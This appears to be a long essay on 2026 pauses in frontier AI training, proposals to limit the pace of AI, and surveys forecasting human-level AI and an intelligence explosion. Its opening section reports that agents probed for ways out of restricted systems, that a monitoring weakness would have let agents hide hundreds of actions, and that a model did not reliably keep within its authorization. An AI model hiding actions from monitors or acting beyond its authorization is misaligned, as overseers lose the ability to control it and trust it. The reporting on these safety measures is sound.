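Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company suspended one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The second pause began on 20 September and covered training of its most capable models. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out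 of its restricted systems, and fixed the weaknesses they found.

Outsiders could check only some of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

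OpenAI also held back a finished model. On 28 September Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. Within months Epoch AI was testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so users probably waited only weeks for a model at least as good.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said the delay did not follow an incident. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model gets its general abilities, by at least six weeks, from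 November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to make its behaviour match its developers' intentions more closely. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller experiments continued, which will make up for some of the lost time, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 people to work such as safety and monitoring, on top of dozens who had already moved.

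The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will be able to check when training starts. It still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month in an October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It also points out that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

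### Whether competitors caught up

Competitors did not stop when OpenAI and Anthropic did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents.

It is hard to tell whether these pauses helped anyone to catch up. The top score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 14 points a year, so even if all progress at a company stopped, a pause of six weeks would cost it

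14 × 6 / 52 ≈ 1.6 points

and a pause of 11 days would cost 0.4. Both are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. After OpenAI's pauses, its GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 were at the top of the index, so OpenAI had not fallen far behind. The effect of Anthropic's delay won't be visible until its next model comes out.

Developers seem to have lost more ground to rivals when they held a model back for longer. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. He has an interest in making Anthropic's sacrifices look large, but the estimate is plausible because rivals are usually only a few months behind. OpenAI said its September pause also came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*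 (2026). OpenAI added that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies kept to similar standards.

### Calls for a common limit

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for companies and governments to coordinate on the pace of AI. He later summarized its three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). First, companies would give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Second, democratic governments and industry would jointly control the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did.

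*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists obstacles to slowing down, including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. Endorsing a slower pace is easy, so the endorsements are weak evidence that any of the four would have accepted a limit that hurt their laboratory.

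The proposals had become more specific by 30 November. Amodei's second essay set out principles for legislation that would let the government block dangerous training runs or releases. His plan would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, though it exempts safety work.

Such a rule would act directly on the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. In the earlier imaginary case where each doubling of software efficiency comes faster than the last, the first ten take about 7.5 months altogether. With a two-month wait between each doubling and the next, they would take

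7.5 + 9 × 2 = 25.5 months

and however fast the research became, the doublings would never come less than two months apart. The real effect would be smaller, since older models could go on doing research during the wait.

A few hours after Amodei, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before they passed each threshold. To measure capability, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Such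 an agreement would have the same weakness as the treaty on biological weapons.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get rules they can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, quotes him as saying that the plan would not work at all for the many small models that businesses customize. He may be right about the costs. But a company's motive for proposing a rule doesn't show that the rule would fail, and a rule that applied only to the largest training runs wouldn't affect most small developers.

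Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. He calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if China seems determined to race.

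The arithmetic supports Lifland on one point. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the Americans can't delay their own progress by more than their original lead before China catches up. Suppose they lead by nine months and halve their pace. China catches up after 18 months, when the Americans have made nine months' worth of progress instead of 18, a delay of nine months. If they stop completely, China catches up after nine months, and the delay is again nine months. Chinese companies learn from American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat too. Even so, Amodei says the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If safety needs several years, an American slowdown can't provide them without an agreement with China.

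### What governments agreed to

President Trump refused to slow AI down. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" it. The same day he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the accord's commitments are voluntary.

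On 3 December the companies in the accord agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These steps might make a later agreement easier to check, but they don't oblige anyone to train models more slowly. Ya Libnan reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

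The talks with China have similar limits. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI. In statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they also promised a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. Before a further round of talks in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Neither government has proposed a joint slowdown. A direct channel can come before real limits, but it doesn't guarantee them. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, years before they first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles.

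Nobody has tested a binding joint halt. In 2026 companies stopped some of their most valuable work for weeks and survived, which many people had doubted they could do. That doesn't show whether they would stop for years, or whether a government could make them.

### The people who decided

A handful of people made most of these decisions. In 2015, Sam Altman thought AI was almost certainly unstoppable. In November 2026, he and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control of the future. Someone else in Altman's position might have kept training through September, and a different president might have supported a binding rule. The pauses changed the timing of particular models by weeks or months, and how much safety work came first.

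Amodei also claims that Anthropic influences how other companies build AI. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. He calls this a "race to the top", but admits that it works better for a leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low to justify this.

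People without such power can also affect a joint decision. Huamani and Chan note that the executives' agreement in September came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the danger to humanity. Anthropic could replace the researcher's work fairly easily, so if the warning helped persuade the executives, it probably did far more to slow AI than the loss of one employee. Some of the executives, however, may have been ready to speak out anyway.

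## What forecasters and researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters put human-level AI anywhere from the early 2030s to the end of the century, depending on who answers and the definition used. A singularity also depends on what would happen after that, but far fewer people have answered questions about it.

### Dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In December 2024 it wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. It removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents, and published the results in September 2026. The respondents' combined forecast gives a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

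*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI Impacts arrived at such dates in its autumn 2023 survey. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, so it may differ from the date a typical respondent would give.

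AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation. In December 2024 the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks, although the two dates should be nearly the same because occupations consist of tasks. Nobody knows why the gap is so large. Respondents have to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, before they answer the question about occupations, and this may make full automation seem harder.

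The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts, whom it surveys every month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. It also surveys superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. In April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists. If so, the median date was 2050. This implies that the chance by 2050 is only about

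0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

so the panel's date is later than it looks beside the 2042 from AI Impacts. The institute also set a high standard, requiring AI to beat nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly not physical.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has an easier test for its "first general AI system", although the system must be able to assemble a model car. In July 2026 the median forecast for such a system was October 2032.

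| Who answered, and when | What AI must be able to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| 1,714 AI researchers, 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| 774 AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| About 1,900 Metaculus users, July 2026 | Pass a fixed set of tests | 2032 |

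### Runaway progress afterwards

Only about 300 of the 2,778 people in the 2023 survey answered each question on an intelligence explosion. One question described an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the chance that this was broadly right was somewhere between 41% and 60%. The other questions asked what would follow human-level AI:

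| What would follow human-level AI | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress | 20% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people | 10% | 60% |

One can roughly combine these answers with the 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047. The chance of explosive progress by 2049 comes to at least

0.5 × 0.2 = 10%

and by 2077 to at least 40%. (The figures are minimums because human-level AI might arrive well before 2047.) Multiplying medians from different groups of people isn't strictly valid, but it shows how much less confident researchers are about a singularity than about human-level AI.

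Most of the answers about explosive progress had not changed since 2016, even though the expected date for human-level AI had moved 14 years earlier. This is not very surprising, because ChatGPT showed researchers what AI could already do but gave them little evidence about how quickly AI could improve itself. Researchers might answer differently now that AI companies have published figures on how much AI contributes to the companies' own research.

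In a more recent poll, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026, the trade publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would be able to help create better versions of itself with little human involvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26% said it already could, and another 21% expected this within two years. The sample is small, and self-improvement alone need not cause an intelligence explosion.

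People who study the question closely disagree too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). But the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that even this group had low confidence in its models of self-improvement. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2034, but he calls the speed of self-improvement one of his biggest blank spots and doubts that anyone else knows it.

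Forecasts of economic growth are much more cautious. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, even under rapid progress, only the people in the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year. That is far from the tenfold acceleration that Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible. Slow adoption may explain some of the difference. Alexander thinks it is as likely as not that at least ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs and actually doing half of them. Someone who agreed with him could expect very fast progress in laboratories and still forecast ordinary growth for years.

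People who expect "the singularity" can expect quite different things, which makes survey answers harder to compare. Emerj's *How Will We Reach the Singularity?* describes interviews with 32 researchers, nearly all of them in AI. Only two named an intelligence explosion as the route. Five expected people to merge with machines, eight expected a gradual change, and one, the economist Robin Hanson, named brain emulation. Others thought it would never happen.

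### Whether present methods are enough

Many researchers who expect human-level AI don't think today's methods will produce it. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to human-level AI. In the Cybernews poll, 52% said a fundamental breakthrough was necessary, 19% that current methods were enough, and 26% that they might be. The two results are hard to compare because "current methods" could include improvements that go well beyond scaling up.

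The Cybernews respondents were nevertheless optimistic about timing. Some 22% said that human-level AI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Adding these to the 52% who think a breakthrough is necessary gives

22 + 44 + 52 = 118%

so at least 18% must belong to both groups. Unless some of them think AI has already reached human level and yet still needs a breakthrough to reach it, they expect someone to make a fundamental discovery within five years.

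This is close to premise 2, that enough people can take the next step. The respondents may be right, since there are more AI researchers than ever, with more money and computing power. But as far as we know, nobody else independently invented the transformer, and a general expectation that somebody will find the next big idea is not evidence that several people are close to it.

### How earlier forecasts have done

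In 1993 Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. Nobody had created it by 2023, though it is hard to say whether people had the means by then. The latest date he expected, 2030, has not yet passed.

Kurzweil's predictions are easier to check, because he made so many. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct. Volunteers organized by the researcher Stuart Armstrong later graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 and judged most wrong. The results may differ partly because the predictions were different, but people also tend to grade themselves generously.

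In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain, by about 2023. The best gaming graphics card of that year cost a little under $1,000 in 2001 money and could do about 8 × 10¹³ standard calculations a second, 240 times too few. It was still about 30 times short if one counts the less precise calculations that AI programs can use. Yet AI in 2023 could do things that most experts had not expected for decades, so the hardware forecast may have mattered less than Kurzweil thought. His best-known dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, have not arrived.

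AI researchers have mostly made the opposite mistake. In 2016 they expected to wait 45 years for machines that could do every task, and in 2024 they expected to wait 18. The expected wait shortened by 27 years, although only eight had passed. About two-thirds of the change in the predicted date came between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, so it would be unwise to extend the trend and conclude that the wait will reach zero in about 2030.

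A change between surveys can also come from a change in who answers. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reduced this problem by recontacting some of the people surveyed in 2016. Its 296 respondents expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016, so the shift towards earlier dates seems to have begun before ChatGPT.

Mathematics may be one of the areas where researchers most underestimated AI's progress. In 2023 they thought it would take 22 years for AI to have an even chance of proving theorems worth publishing in top journals. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that OpenAI released a collection of manuscripts on AI's progress in mathematics on 6 October 2026. If leading journals would accept even a few of the results, AI reached that point about 19 years earlier than the researchers expected.

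Recent forecasts were also generally too slow. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. Things they said would happen in six months typically took six to 18. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, the 2026 report of a long-running Stanford study of AI also concludes that few people had predicted the progress of the previous five years.

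Other predictions were much too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September, and four had failed, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most. The only success was about a test, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while three of the four failures were about AI doing people's jobs. With only five cases, this could be chance, though it fits the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in ordinary work.

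I would therefore move the researchers' dates somewhat earlier. AI Impacts collected its latest answers before most of the progress Todd describes, and it probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. I would not move the dates as much as the researchers' errors on benchmarks suggest, because human-level AI has to do ordinary work as well as pass tests.

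### How much a survey can settle

The wording of a question can change forecasts more than a year of news about AI does. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half of its respondents to name the years in which human-level AI would become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. It asked the other half how likely human-level AI was in 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% date was 17 years away by the first method and 34 years away by the second. AI Impacts gives the two methods equal weight, which is reasonable, but nobody knows which is better.

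Readers can misunderstand a forecast too. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. In fact, the average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say the rapid scenario fitted best. The Institute corrected its report after a reader pointed this out in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still have answered 23%, if they thought that share of their colleagues would choose the rapid scenario.

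A large sample helps less than one might think when respondents have read the same papers and seen the same products. If everyone's errors have a correlation of ρ with everyone else's, n opinions are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.25, the 1,580 researchers in the latest survey would be worth about four. Nobody has measured ρ, but it is unlikely to be zero. It may be higher in smaller communities. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* complained that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, given them memos by leading members of the group, and then polled them.

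These forecasts are also poor evidence on whether people could stop AI. When AI Impacts asked for dates by which machines could do every task, it told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". For individual tasks, it told them to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to do the work. A respondent who thought a worldwide ban was likely could still have answered 2042. A disaster might lead to such a ban, and the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

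The question in the 2023 survey most relevant to whether individuals matter was how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of various inputs. Respondents considered every input important, but thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. Suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100%, so some had probably misread the question.

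Even a perfect answer would not tell us much about how much one person matters. In the growth equation, with λ at 0.6, halving the number of researchers slows progress by about 34%, while losing one in a thousand slows it by 0.06%. But the equation treats researchers as interchangeable, which is the point in dispute.

A survey could instead ask how many months later human-level AI would arrive if a particular company had never existed. Nobody could check the answers, but forecasters could also predict how soon a rival will match a company's next model. Within a year or so, we would know how good they were at judging which companies are replaceable.
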